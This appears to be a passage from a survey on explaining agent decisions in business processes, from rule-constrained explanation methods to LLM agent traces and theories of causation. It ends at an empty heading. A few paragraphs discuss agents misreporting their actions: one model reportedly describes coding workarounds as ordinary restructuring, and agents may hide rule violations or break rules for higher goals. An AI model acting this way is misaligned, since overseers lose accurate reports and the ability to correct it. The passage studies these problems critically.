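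It is harder to establish whether the explanations improved. In one of the five splits, the two versions ranked different features as most important for 49 of the 200 applications. In 46 of these, ordinary LIME ranked the type of employee first, while the extended version ranked the credit or risk score first. Two of the paper's authors independently wrote down which feature they expected a proper explanation to rank first. They agreed on 47 cases, and their choice matched the extended version in 36 and ordinary LIME in 11.

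Amit and colleagues conclude that their method gives correct and significantly more adequate explanations, but their comparison measures agreement with two people who knew the process, which is closer to plausibility than to soundness. In this process the score also determines the type of employee, so no permitted neighbour shows a low-scoring applicant with a novice. A researcher would need that case to separate the effect of the score from that of the employee. Some of the unrealistic evidence that the rules remove could therefore have helped to identify the cause.

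Step 3 also keeps every neighbour on the original's route through the process. The applicant who asked for $1,025 might want to know whether a request for $900 would have succeeded, but the method cannot show this because the smaller request belongs to the other route. Amit and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a small, simple process with complete runs and included only rules about sequence.

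### Suggesting only runs that could happen

A related method produces *counterfactual explanations*, which describe a small change that would have led to a different outcome. *Generating Counterfactual Explanations Under Temporal Constraints* (Buliga, Di Francescomarino and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of an estate agency whose software predicts that a rental negotiation will fail. The customer has just booked an appointment to discuss the offer. One explanation suggests that the customer send the required documents instead. Another moves the agency's manual check ahead of its automatic check, which the agency never does. This breaks the rule $(\neg\text{manual check})\ \mathsf{U}\ \text{automatic check}$, which means that no manual check takes place until there has been an automatic one.

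Buliga and colleagues search for alternatives with a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly combines and alters candidate runs and keeps the best. When a standard version treated rule compliance as one goal among several, an average of 80% to 99% of its runs complied, depending on how many activities the rules covered. Two strategies in the paper guarantee compliance. The simpler one keeps every activity that the rules mention in place and replaces only the others. The more flexible one converts the rules into an automaton, a diagram of states in which each activity leads from one state to the next. It can replace any activity with another that leads to the same state.

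The guarantee leaves fewer alternatives to choose from. On records of real loan applications from 2017, with rules that covered half of the activities, the simpler strategy's suggestions differed from the original run at 9% of the steps, compared with 60% for the standard algorithm. Small changes are easier to follow, but the suggestions also differed much less from each other (11% of steps, compared with 61%). The strategy also never changes an activity that appears in a rule, even where the rules would allow it.

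Both methods help meet the demand for possibility. Neither gives a rule to the person who asked, so the loan applicant would learn that the credit score mattered but not that the bank sends everyone below 700 to a skilled employee.

### A robot that cites its rules

Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Justifications for Norm-Related Agent Decisions*, built a system that does cite rules. Its test case is a simulated robot in a shop that sells a pair of glasses and a watch. The robot's user wants both, but the robot can afford only one. It has two rules:

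$$\langle o\rangle.\,\mathsf{G}\,\neg(\text{leave}\wedge\text{holding}(o)\wedge\neg\text{bought}(o))$$

$$\langle o\rangle.\,\mathsf{F}\,(\text{leave}\wedge\text{holding}(o))$$

The first rule forbids the robot to leave with anything it hasn't bought, and the second requires it to leave with everything. The symbol $\langle o\rangle$ means the robot counts one violation per object for which a rule fails. Its planner first minimises violations of the rule against stealing, so no number of wanted items can compensate for a theft.

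| Option | Items stolen | Wanted items left behind |
|---|---:|---:|
| Buy the glasses | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch | 0 | 1 |
| Buy nothing and leave | 0 | 2 |
| Buy the watch and steal the glasses | 1 | 0 |

Buying the glasses and buying the watch are equally good, and the robot buys the glasses. When the user asks why the robot did or didn't do something, the system looks for a run in which the robot did the opposite. If there is none, the robot answers that the alternative was impossible, as it does when asked why it didn't buy everything. If there is one, the system compares the violations in the two runs. When asked why it didn't leave with everything, the robot says that it could have, but that this would have broken more important rules. On request, it describes the theft this would have required. When asked why it bought the glasses, it says that it could have avoided buying them without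 breaking a more important rule.

These explanations are likely to be sound, because the planner used the same rules and priorities to choose the robot's actions. They also show which choices the rules required and which the rules left open, such as the order of the email and the database entry in the assignment example.

Kasenberg and colleagues showed dialogues with the robot to 89 people. One version gave the full explanations. Another gave brief answers, for example that the alternative would have broken more important rules, without naming those rules. A third had the same content as the full version but inserted nearly literal translations of the formulas. People who read the full version agreed more strongly that they understood what the robot was trying to communicate and how it made decisions. They also trusted the robot more than readers of the literal version did, but the difference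 in trust between the full and brief versions narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.060). Kasenberg and colleagues nevertheless count their hypothesis about trust as confirmed. They measured how well people felt they understood the robot but did not ask them to predict what it would do next.

### A scheduler with penalties

The nurse scheduler in Merhout and Inclezan's paper plans a month of hospital shifts under twenty policies. One forbids understaffing, another obliges the agent to give each nurse two consecutive days off, and the other eighteen concern individual nurses' preferences. In AOPL, a rule can be strict, or it can contain the word "normally", which allows exceptions, and a separate statement can give one such rule priority over another. The scheduler can break even a strict rule, but doing so adds a penalty, and it looks for the schedule with the lowest total. Putting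 one nurse on a night shift that needs three adds 7 points (5 plus the shortfall of 2), while ignoring a nurse's preference adds 3.

The program explains a decision by forbidding it and planning the month again. For example, if the user asks why Zelda has Saturday 3 February 2024 off, the program adds a constraint that she cannot have that day off, runs the solver and finds a penalty of 3 for violating her preference for Saturdays. It then prints the violated policy in English as the reason for the original decision.

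The method is less reliable when the search is hard. In one example, the user asks why Howard, who has no preferences, did not get the day shift on 8 February. With Howard on that shift, the solver can't finish its search, so the program stops once five seconds pass without a new schedule and uses the latest one it found. In that schedule, Yanni works at night although she prefers days. The explanation cites her preference but opens with the claim that "all possible schedules would violate policies", which an unfinished search can't establish. It includes a note that other schedules may violate different policies, but omits the possibility that one of them might violate none.

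Merhout and Inclezan showed both explanations to 12 people. Nine said that each explanation made sense without rereading. Three wanted more information about Zelda's case and five about Howard's, and one commented that the explanation should include all the reasons for the decision. The study did not compare these explanations with any other type, and readers had no way to notice that the claim about all possible schedules was unproven.

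Both systems start with rules that someone has written down. For organisations without written rules, Calvanese and colleagues suggest that LLMs could draft frames from ordinary text, or that algorithms could infer rules from the records of well-behaved agents. An inferred rule may only be a habit, however. If agents have always emailed the student before updating the database, an algorithm might infer that they are obliged to, and an explanation could then cite a rule that nobody made.

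LLM agents usually receive their rules as text in a prompt, so no calculation of penalties connects the rule an agent cites with the action it took. An auditor can test whether the rule affected the action by deleting the rule and running the agent again several times. If the agent passes GreenBox's case to a human buyer just as often without the rule about further documents, that rule probably wasn't the reason.

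### When the agent has broken a rule

Suppose the assignment agent accepts work that arrived an hour late because it read the deadline in the wrong time zone. A sound explanation must report that the work was late, that the rule required a rejection and that the agent accepted the work because of the time-zone error. This explanation conforms to the frame because it measures the action against the right rule. An explainer that took "conform" to mean "describe only permitted behaviour" would have to misreport the arrival time or invent an exception.

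The requirement that an explanation describe something possible applies only to rules the agent cannot break, such as an approval rule that the payment system enforces. If the rule exists only in the agent's prompt, the agent may have paid before getting approval. An explainer that put the approval first because the rule requires it would then hide the violation.

Methods that keep explanations within the rules can run into difficulty when the original run broke one. Amit and colleagues assume that the records contain no errors. If a bank had sent a low-scoring applicant to a novice by mistake, their editing step would assign a skilled employee to every similar neighbour, and the mistake would disappear from the data that LIME uses. Buliga and colleagues prove their guarantee only for original runs that obey the rules. For a run that broke a rule, the most useful counterfactual might be the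 same run with the violation corrected, but their simpler strategy leaves every activity named in the rule unchanged.

When the user asks which rules it broke, the shop robot admits that it did not leave the store while holding the watch. It can also justify this, because every alternative was at least as bad. But Kasenberg and colleagues assume that the robot always finds the best plan under its rules, so their system does not allow for a better alternative. If a faulty sensor had led the robot to believe that it had paid for the watch, its rules would not justify the theft. A sound explanation would have to cite the false belief, which no comparison of rules would reveal.

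*Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) describes agents that may deliberately break rules when they cannot otherwise achieve an important goal, such as helping in a rescue operation. They use penalties to choose the non-compliant plan with the least serious repercussions. An explanation of such a plan should name the rule, the penalty and the goal that the agent put above the rule, so that the people responsible can decide whether they agree with that priority. *Governance of Autonomous Agents on the Web* (2022) lists whether an explanation can excuse a violation as an open question.

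Training can also give an agent a reason to hide violations. Calvanese and colleagues want rewards that make it beneficial for agents to stay within their frame. If those rewards depended on the agent's own account of its behaviour, they could favour accounts that make every action look compliant. GPT-6 Astra's habit of describing its coding workarounds as ordinary restructuring is an example of such accounts, though it may have a different cause.

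OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* proposes a separate reward for honesty. After its main answer, the model produces a "confession", which is judged during training only on its honesty. If the model truthfully admits that it violated its instructions, its reward increases. Willison (2026) quotes four OpenAI researchers who compare this to an anonymous tip line where the model can turn itself in and still keep whatever reward the misbehaviour earned. They hypothesise that this will teach models to confess as honestly as possible. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils ‘Confessions’ Method to Make AI Models Honest* (2025) calls the technique a proof of concept.

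A confession reports how well the model followed its instructions and whether it cut corners. It could tell a teacher that the agent broke the rule by accepting late work, but the teacher would also need to know about the time-zone error to keep the agent from doing so again.

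## Capturing the context that mattered

The agent made the time-zone error when it read the deadline, perhaps dozens of steps before it accepted the late assignment. The error isn't visible in the later step, where the agent compares two times and correctly finds that one is earlier. The second of the four properties is that explanations should capture the context that affected the agent. That context can include earlier events in the same run, as here, events in other runs and conditions outside the process.

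### Reasons outside the current step

*AI-Augmented Business Process Management Systems*, a 2022 manifesto, uses the term *situation-aware explainability* for the ability to explain a decision in its wider context. It says an explainer often cannot find the reason for a decision by "local" inference, which considers only the current task. In its example, a patient is waiting for surgery when a new lab result removes the need to operate. Locally, everything is in order, because a doctor has decided to operate and the patient is next on the list. To notice the problem, the system needs a record that the decision was based on an earlier lab result. It could then stop the process and return to the point where a doctor can reassess the decision.

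The manifesto therefore recommends that when the system reaches a conclusion, it also explicitly store the assumptions and rules behind it, so that an explainer can trace the current step back to its root causes. The manifesto compares this to the reason maintenance systems of the 1970s, programs that recorded which facts supported each conclusion and withdrew the conclusion if its support failed. With these records, the system can answer "why is this patient waiting?" and identify what to undo when the answer no longer holds.

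The manifesto considers time the most prominent contextual factor. It also mentions location and the grouping of objects, as when a claims process treats different types of customers differently. It presents situation-aware explainability as a research direction and doesn't describe a working system.

### Adding situations to the log

In *Situation-Aware eXplainability for Business Processes Enabled by Complex Events*, Amit, Fournier and colleagues (2023) built one part of such a system. They used complex event processing, in which software watches a stream of events and reports any combination that matches a predefined pattern. They call such a combination a *situation*.

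Their test case was a simulated loan process like the one they had used for their extension of LIME. They invented three situations that lead to a rejection:

- More than four applications pile up on one employee's desk, and the employee rejects new ones to save time.
- An application remains undecided for more than two days.
- Someone applies for more than $1,000 during a Covid-19 lockdown, when a temporary guideline rules out such loans.

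A table with one row per application doesn't show any of these directly. The pile on the desk depends on other applications, and the lockdown begins and ends outside the bank. The method adds the situations in six steps:

1. The researchers convert the table into an event log, with a time for every completed task.
2. They define the patterns that the engine should look for.
3. A program compresses the recorded times, so that four days of events take five minutes to replay.
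4. The engine reads the replayed events and adds a new event to the log whenever a pattern matches.
5. The researchers change the outcome of affected applications to a rejection, because the original simulation did not include the situations.
6. They convert the enriched log back into a table with extra columns for the situations.

A bank using the method live on its own data would need only steps 2, 4 and 6. The researchers trained a decision tree on 800 of their 1,000 applications to predict whether the bank would accept each one, then used SHAP to explain individual predictions. They did this with and without the extra columns.

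In 26 test cases, one of the situations was the true reason for the rejection. Without the extra columns, SHAP never ranked that reason first. In one case, it attributed the rejection to the applicant's risk score, when the true reason was that the employee's desk was full. With the extra columns, SHAP ranked the true reason first in all 26 cases, and the decision tree's overall accuracy rose from 97% to 100%.

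The comparison was almost certain to come out this way. Without enrichment, the table had no column for the true reason, so SHAP could not have ranked it first. For the enriched version, the researchers had defined each situation, made it decisive by hand and marked the applications it affected. The result shows that an attribution method can pick out a decisive circumstance once somebody has put it in the data, but not that anyone at a real bank would have known to include it.

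Amit and colleagues acknowledge that this is mainly a job for an expert on the process. They suggest that low accuracy may indicate a missing situation, but their own results show that predictions can be accurate even when one is missing. Without the extra columns, the model still correctly predicted the rejection of all eight test applications that the lockdown guideline had decided, but SHAP gave a wrong main reason for every one.

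The lockdown tests also showed two weaknesses of SHAP. When the table recorded the lockdown and the loan amount separately, SHAP failed to rank both at the top. It did so only after the researchers added a column for whether the amount exceeded $1,000, the guideline's threshold. In one application for a smaller loan, where the guideline didn't apply, SHAP still listed the lockdown as a factor against the applicant, though not as the main one.

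An applicant who is told that the desk was full may ask which applications were on it. *Explainable Queries over Event Logs* (2020) describes an extension of BeepBeep, a program library for processing logs, that traces each derived event back to the log entries that produced it. An explainer with such a tool could list the applications.

### Event knowledge graphs

The pile on the desk is hard to find in an ordinary event log because it involves several runs at once. Employee $e$ has a full desk at time $t$ if

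$$\bigl|\{a:\ \text{assigned}(a,e)\le t<\text{decided}(a)\}\bigr|>4$$

The formula counts every application $a$ that the employee has received but not yet decided. An event log with one run identifier per event splits these applications into separate sequences, so no sequence contains all of them. *Multi-Dimensional Event Data in Graph Databases* (2020) argues more generally that most processes involve several related entities, and that sequential logs cannot represent their behaviour correctly.

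An *event knowledge graph* stores each event as a node and connects it to every entity it concerns. For example, "employee 7 receives application 1041" is connected to both the employee and the application. Arrows link each entity's events in order. The application's arrows show its history, the employee's arrows show their workload, and the two paths cross at the events they share. An explainer that starts at the rejection can therefore switch to the employee's path and find the other applications. *Process mining over multiple behavioral dimensions*, a handbook chapter on these graphs, describes the result as a network of events.

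The arrows record order, but an event can follow another without depending on it. *Why are my Pizzas late?* (Fahland, Fournier and colleagues, 2023) adds one kind of arrow for the usual flow of activities and another for causes, so that one graph can hold both. The SAX4BPM software (Fahland, Fournier and colleagues, 2024) also stores its enriched logs in a knowledge graph.

The original event knowledge graphs did not account for attributes that change over time, but an explainer needs the values that held when the agent acted. If a company rewrites its policy on hosting regions in June, the new wording can't explain a score from May.

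### Context that is already in the log

Sometimes an explanation method leaves out a relevant circumstance that the log contains. *Outcome-oriented local explanation using context-aware process patterns* (Vazifehdoostirani, Buliga and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a hypothetical patient based on a hospital's sepsis records. A model predicts that the patient will have to return to the emergency room. Staff measured the patient's C-reactive protein, a marker of inflammation, and later counted white blood cells. The tests occur in the same order in patients with good and bad predicted outcomes, so a method that considers only order can't use them to explain the prediction. The paper proposes that an interval of more than two hours between the tests leads to a good outcome, and one of less than 45 minutes to a bad one.

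The figures in the example don't quite fit this rule. The patient had an interval of exactly two hours, and so did one of the artificial patients with a good predicted outcome. Even a perfect fit wouldn't show that waiting helps, since doctors might order tests closer together for patients who are already in greater danger.

Vazifehdoostirani and colleagues generate artificial runs similar to the one being explained and look for patterns that combine the order of activities with times and other data. They then train a simple model on these patterns to imitate the original prediction model. On real event logs, adding context improved the results, especially the simple model's accuracy, by 2% to 20% depending on the log. This is evidence that the simple model imitates the prediction model more closely, but not that it better explains why patients return to hospital.

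*Feature Attribution-Based Explainability Analysis of Deep Learning Models in Predictive Process Monitoring* (2026) captures context by explaining stretches of a run instead of single events. Its method starts a new stretch where the usual pattern of one activity following another changes, and calculates a SHAP value for each stretch. In records of loan applications from 2017, it found recurring stretches associated with accepted and cancelled applications. But when runs vary a lot, the stretches become very short and specific to individual runs. LLM agents choose their own steps, so explanations of their runs may well have this problem.

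### What an LLM agent's trajectory leaves out

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a survey of 71 works, catalogue the sources from which software can record an agent's run. Five of them supply most of the buyer agent's context:

| Source of context | Example | What the trajectory may omit |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | The weights for scoring offers | Who last changed them, and why |
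| Memory | A note about suppliers without certificates | The earlier run that produced the note |
| Retrieved documents | GreenBox's past contracts | Documents that the search failed to return |
| Tool results | "No certificate found" | That the tool cannot read scanned images |
| Other agents' messages | A warning from a legal agent | What the legal agent based it on |

Memory is a particularly important source of context because it lets one run affect another. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) cites evidence that agents closely follow the past experiences they retrieve. It recommends linking every stored lesson to the run it came from, so that developers can trace bad guidance. It also warns that, within a single run, a failure at step 15 may stem from a decision at step 3.

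Even a trajectory that contained all five sources in full would not show which items affected the agent's action. Wang and colleagues distinguish *use*, which the software running the agent can log directly, from *dependence*, which someone has to infer. For example, the log may show that the buyer agent opened a rival's bid. To find out whether the bid affected GreenBox's score, a tester could remove it and run the agent again. Wang and colleagues consider the agent's own statements about what it relied on to be the weakest evidence.

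They also distinguish influence from justification. If the memory note is out of date, it may have lowered GreenBox's score without justifying the lower score. A sound explanation still has to mention the note, ideally with a warning that it is out of date.

Developers can recover some of the missing links from the data that passes between steps. *AgentTrails* (Wu, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) converts trajectories into graphs that connect each tool call to its inputs and outputs. A developer can see that a file produced at step 3 went into step 5, and can compare several runs side by side. The graph narrows down what could have affected step 5, but the file may have contained nothing that mattered.

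An auditor also needs to be able to trust the record. None of the tracing systems that Wang and colleagues reviewed is reported to protect its records against later changes, so the company under investigation could alter the evidence.

### Three tests for including a fact

"Rich" context can't mean all of it. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) notes that the record of a long task can exceed 100,000 tokens, most of which have nothing to do with any given failure. An explainer could decide what to include by applying one or more of three tests:

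- *Access:* did the agent have access to the fact?
- *Difference:* would changing the fact have changed the action?
- *Novelty:* is the fact new to the explainee?

To see how they differ, suppose the note in the buyer agent's memory caps the compliance score at 3 for any supplier without a certificate. Without the cap, the agent would have given GreenBox a 7, enough for acceptance. As before, GreenBox's certificate is a scan that the search tool can't read. The agent also has a rival's bid on file, but it scores each offer separately. GreenBox asks why the agent passed the offer to a human buyer instead of accepting it.

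| Fact | Access | Difference | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A memory note caps the compliance score | yes | yes | yes |
| The search tool cannot read scans | no | yes | yes |
| The threshold is 5.0, as the call for bids stated | yes | yes | no |
| A rival offered $1.1 million | yes | no | yes |
| GreenBox lost a contract over delays | yes | no | no |

The lost contract fails the difference test because even a reputation score of 8 instead of 4 would have brought the total to only 4.85. The lost contract probably did lower the reputation score, so it would belong in an answer to the question "why is our reputation score 4?" The test's result depends on what is being explained.

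Only the memory note passes all three tests, but an explanation limited to the note would be poor, because GreenBox would not learn that it only has to send the certificate in another format. The access test excludes the problem with the scan, although that problem helped cause the low score. Access is a better test of what the agent's own reasons could have been. The agent didn't know that its tool couldn't read scans, so this can't have been one of its reasons.

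An agent that explains itself from its own trajectory will miss some causes, and someone who knows the tool has to add them. Better logging inside the agent won't always help. Calvanese and colleagues want the frame to restrict each agent to the process context it needs, which limits the damage if an attacker takes control of the agent. The same restriction can keep the agent from learning why it received the information it did.

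The difference test comes closest to the wording of the second property, which refers to information that *affects* behaviour. On its own, however, it admits too much, because the agent would also have acted differently if its database had been offline or if the company had needed no software. GreenBox can take these conditions for granted, so the novelty test excludes them. The difference test can also miss a cause that has a backup. If two notes imposed the same cap, removing only one wouldn't change what the agent did. Formal theories of causation address this problem.

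The novelty test should also consider whether the reader knows that a fact mattered, not only whether they know the fact. GreenBox knows the threshold but may suspect that it lost to a cheaper rival, so the explanation should still mention the threshold. A good answer might be: "Your total was 4.05, and we need 5.0. Our rules cap the compliance score at 3 if we find no certificate, and our search tool cannot read scans. Please send your certificate as a text document." This leaves out the rival's bid, which had no effect and which the agent may not reveal.

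The access test is still a useful first filter, because testers can't rerun an agent once for every sentence in a 100,000-token record, and items the agent never opened are less likely to have mattered. Testers should add known tool limitations to the list by hand.

### What the explainee needs to know

To apply the novelty test, an explainer has to know something about the explainee. Sanneman and Shah (2022), in *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, derive the content of explanations from what people need to know for their tasks. They borrow the concept of *situation awareness* from human factors research, which studies how people work with machines. It has three levels: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means and projecting what will happen next. Their framework has a type of explanation for each:

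| Level | Content of the explanation | Example for GreenBox |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | What the system did or is doing | The agent passed the case to a human buyer |
| Comprehension | Why it did so, given its goals and constraints | It found no certificate, so the cap applied |
| Projection | What it will do next or would do in other circumstances | With a readable certificate, the total would be 5.05 |

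Designers work out which information belongs at each level by listing a person's goals, the decisions each goal requires and the information each decision requires. GreenBox wants to win a contract and has to decide whether to bid again, so it needs to know about the scan. An auditor deciding whether the agent treated suppliers equally needs to know whether it applied the cap to everyone. Sanneman and Shah give the example of a planetary rover with an engineer who monitors its health and a scientist who monitors its research. The engineer needs to know how much battery power a route will use, while the scientist needs to know which features of a rock led to its classification. Giving both of them everything could overload them, so designers using the framework also consider workload when deciding what to explain and how often.

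Under the framework, researchers measure success by freezing a simulated task at random moments and asking the person factual questions, such as whether the rover has enough power to reach the next site and finish its work there. *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming* (2022) uses three multiple-choice questions for each level to study which levels explanations support. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) adapts the framework to self-driving cars, with explanations that combine elements such as the traffic scenario, the chosen action and its cause. The paper predicts that this approach will support perception and comprehension, but makes no such claim for projection.

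In situation-aware explainability, Amit and colleagues use "situation" for circumstances that affect the process, such as a full desk or a lockdown, whereas Sanneman and Shah are concerned with what a person knows about the system and its surroundings. The buyer agent's situation when it scored GreenBox is fixed, but GreenBox's awareness changes with every answer it receives. An explainer needs to know the agent's situation to work out which explanations could be true, and the explainee's awareness to choose which of them to give.

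The freeze test also depends on both, because it compares a person's answers with the correct ones. For a question about battery power, the researchers can read the correct answer from the simulation. For a question about why an LLM agent gave a score of 3, they first have to establish the real reason. If they took it from the agent's own explanation, GreenBox could get a perfect score for repeating a false explanation.

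## What it means for one action to depend causally on another

If GreenBox asks why it got a 3 for compliance, the answer has to name something the score depended on, not just something that came before it. The third of the four properties is that explanations should reflect *causal execution dependencies* among an agent's actions.

*The WHY in Business Processes* uses the last steps of a loan application to illustrate the difference between following a step and depending on it. Once the bank accepts an application, it emails the client and archives the file. Each of these steps depends only on the acceptance, but archiving usually takes longer, so it tends to appear after the email in the event log. Software that reconstructs the process from the order of events may draw arrows from acceptance to email to archive. A manager who reads the arrows as causes would wrongly conclude that the bank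 never archives a file without sending an email, and that faster emails would mean faster archiving.

### Necessity, timing, trigger and content

Researchers on business processes agree that following is not enough, but they describe what else is needed in at least three ways.

*The WHY in Business Processes* explains in its background section that A causes B if B cannot happen without A, so anyone who sees B can infer that A happened earlier. Dependence here means *necessity*. For example, if a purchasing system blocks every unapproved payment, payment depends on approval.

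The paper's formal definition concerns *timing* instead. B depends on A if the time at which A executes determines the time at which B executes. Let $t(A)$ be the time of A, and let $do(t(A)=c)$ mean that somebody sets this time from outside, for example by assigning more staff. B depends on A if two such settings, $c_1$ and $c_2$, lead to different probabilities for the time of B:

$$p\bigl(t(B)=b\mid do(t(A)=c_1)\bigr)\neq p\bigl(t(B)=b\mid do(t(A)=c_2)\bigr)$$

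The choice is practical, since every event log contains times and an algorithm can look for such dependencies across many runs.

Calvanese and colleagues give a third description in their list of open challenges. They distinguish actions that merely follow one another from cases where one action directly *triggers* the other.

These descriptions can conflict. Suppose a company pays all approved invoices on the last day of the month, and a manager approves one on 3 June. The approval is necessary because the company wouldn't pay the invoice without it. But if the manager had approved it on 12 June, the company would still have paid it on 30 June. A later approval changes the payment date only if it misses the payment run. The calendar triggers the payment, not the approval. If triggers and mere succession were the only categories, the approval would count as mere succession, even though it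 is the reason the company was allowed to pay.

One action can affect when another starts without being necessary for it. If an agent downloads a large file before it checks a supplier's references, the download affects when the check starts, but the agent could have done the check without it. Similarly, a supplier's reply may trigger an evaluation that would have started anyway when the deadline passed.

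For an LLM agent that works through its steps one at a time, none of the three descriptions is very informative. A delay in any step delays all later steps, so the timing of every action depends on every earlier one. The software around the model calls the model again as soon as a tool returns a result, so each action also triggers the next. And unless something blocks the agent, few of its actions are strictly necessary for any other.

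GreenBox wants to know about a dependence of *content*, in which the output of A affects what the agent does in B. If the search had found a certificate, the agent would still have scored the offer at about the same time, but the score would have been higher. The agent might also have skipped checking past contracts. *The WHY in Business Processes* allows for dependencies through attributes other than time, such as the number of resources assigned to a task, but does not pursue them.

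| Reading | Question | Approval on 3 June and payment on 30 June | Certificate search and compliance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Is B impossible without A? | yes | no |
| Timing | Would moving A move B? | only if A misses the payment run | yes |
| Trigger | Does A directly set off B? | no | no, other steps come between |
| Content | Would a different output of A change B? | no, if the invoice fixes the amount | yes |

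An explainer that reports "B depended on A" should therefore specify the kind of dependence. GreenBox could not use the information that a slower certificate search would have delayed its score.

### Dependence and physical connection

Philosophers have argued about the more basic question of what makes any event the cause of another. Lewis's *Causation* begins with two definitions that David Hume presented as one. In the first, a cause is an object followed by another, where all similar objects are followed by similar ones. On that view, the bank's email would cause the archiving if emails like it were always followed by archiving. In the second, which Lewis built his theory on, the effect would never have existed without the cause.

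Lewis works out what would have happened without the cause by considering the possible worlds where the cause is missing but which are otherwise most like the actual one. If the effect is missing there too, it depends on the cause. He also counts an event as a cause if a chain of such dependences leads from it to the effect. Collins, Hall and Paul, in *Counterfactuals and Causation*, call this general approach the clear favourite among philosophers who want to explain causal facts in terms of what happens and the fundamental laws of nature.

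James Woodward's version replaces the missing cause with an intervention. A causes B if somebody could change B by changing A, provided the intervention affects B only through A. Suspending the manager's account would be a fair test of whether payment depends on approval, but a strike that closed both the manager's office and the payment department would not, because it would stop the payment directly. Interventions also give causation a direction. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, point out that the height of a flagpole explains the length of its shadow, but not the other way round. A taller pole would cast a longer shadow, but shortening the shadow with a lamp would not change the pole's height.

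Wesley Salmon and Phil Dowe look for a physical connection instead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Processes* describes the main task of such theories as distinguishing causal processes, such as a billiard ball crossing a table, from pseudo-processes, such as a moving shadow. Salmon's early test was whether a process can transmit a mark. A scratch on a billiard ball travels with the ball. If someone holds a red filter close to a wall while a searchlight sweeps across it, the spot turns red only there.

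Dowe's *Causality and Conserved Quantities* reports that Salmon later defined causal processes by their transmission of an invariant quantity instead of their capacity to transmit a mark. Dowe requires only that an object possess a conserved quantity, such as energy or momentum. In *Causes are Physically Connected to their Effects*, he argues that a series of causal processes and interactions must link cause and effect, with the processes exchanging a conserved quantity in each interaction.

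The two families may be less separate than they look. Froeyman, in *The Ontology of Causal Process Theories*, argues that Salmon's mark theory reduces to a counterfactual one. This is plausible because most billiard balls have no scratch, so whether a ball *can* transmit one depends on what would happen if somebody scratched it.

The bigger problem with using physical connection to explain an agent is that too many things are connected. Electrical signals carry every document in the prompt to the model, including a rival's bid that makes no difference to the score. A physical connection therefore doesn't show which documents mattered, and neither does a log of what the agent opened.

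### A missing check and a spare agent

The two families disagree most clearly about omissions. Suppose the buyer agent pays an invoice without checking whether the company has already paid it, and the supplier receives the money twice. If the agent had checked, it would not have paid again, so the second payment depends on its failure to check. For Dowe, that failure isn't a cause, because no physical process can start from an event that didn't happen.

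Dowe gives the example of not throwing a rock through the window across the road one morning. On a simple dependence theory, he caused the window to stay intact, and so did everyone else who could have thrown a rock and didn't. The same problem affects the double payment. The finance director didn't check the invoice either, nor did anyone else in the building, and any of them could have prevented the loss, so the theory counts them all as causes of it.

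A company that wants to prevent another double payment needs an explanation that counts the missing check as a cause, but doesn't list every employee as a cause because they didn't make the check either. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern 2008) concludes that equations describing what depends on what are not enough, and combines them with a theory of defaults about what normally happens. The agent's frame can supply some of these defaults. If it assigns the check to the buyer agent, that agent's omission departs from the norm and the finance director's does not.

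Redundant causes create the opposite difficulty. Suppose two agents monitor a payment server, and each should file a ticket when the server fails, unless it finds an existing one. The server fails and both agents notice. Agent 1 files a ticket. Agent 2 is about to do the same, but finds the ticket and stops.

Dowe's theory correctly identifies agent 1 as the cause of the ticket, because a physical connection runs from agent 1 to the ticket and none runs from agent 2. Agent 2 would have filed the ticket if agent 1 had not, so under the simple dependence test agent 1 is not a cause, even though its name is on the ticket. Philosophers call this kind of case *preemption*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Lewis proposed a fairly radical revision of his theory because of doubts about how it handled preemption.

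The timing definition in *The WHY in Business Processes* treats causation as dependence, as Woodward does. It concerns how the time of one task would change if somebody changed the time of another. The paper calls this definition "external" and contrasts it with the interaction between the inner workings of two activities, which would be closer to Salmon's subject.

The word "process" can obscure this difference because it has two senses here. Salmon's processes are things like moving balls and pulses of light, while a business process is a set of coordinated activities. The "causal processes" that Calvanese and colleagues name as one source of their four properties are business processes. They do write of one action triggering another, which suggests a connection more than a dependence, but they require no conserved quantity.

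### Halpern's definition of an actual cause

An account of causation can handle preemption and still be based on dependence. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) revises a definition that Halpern and Judea Pearl first published in 2001. The definition concerns *actual causality*, the causes of a particular event, rather than *type causality*, which covers general claims such as "smoking causes lung cancer". GreenBox's question is about one event, so it concerns actual causality, whereas the statement that payments depend on approvals is a general claim.

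The definition needs a causal model $M$, which consists of variables and an equation for each variable that the model explains. The context $u$ gives the values of everything determined outside the model. The expression $(M,u)\models\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ is true in that model and context, and $[X\leftarrow x']\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ would be true if somebody set $X$ to $x'$. Then $X=x$ is an actual cause of $\varphi$ if three conditions hold:

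1. Both happened: $(M,u)\models X=x\wedge\varphi$.
2. There is a set of variables $W$, whose actual values are $w$, and an alternative value $x'$ such that $(M,u)\models[X\leftarrow x',\,W\leftarrow w]\,\neg\varphi$.
3. $X$ is minimal, which means that no smaller part of it satisfies the first two conditions. ($X$ can stand for several variables at once.)

A suspected cause is a cause if it contains nothing superfluous and if the outcome would disappear without it when some set $W$ of other facts is held as it really was. When $W$ is empty, the second condition simply tests whether the outcome would have happened anyway.

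Halpern's 2015 version added the restriction to actual values. The 2001 version also allowed the other variables to take values they never had, with some safeguards. In one counterexample, A loads B's gun, B doesn't shoot, and C kills a prisoner with a different gun. Under the 2001 version, A's loading is a cause of the death, because the definition allows a situation in which B shoots and C doesn't. Under the 2015 version, B still doesn't shoot, so A's loading makes no difference to the death.

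### The ticket, worked through

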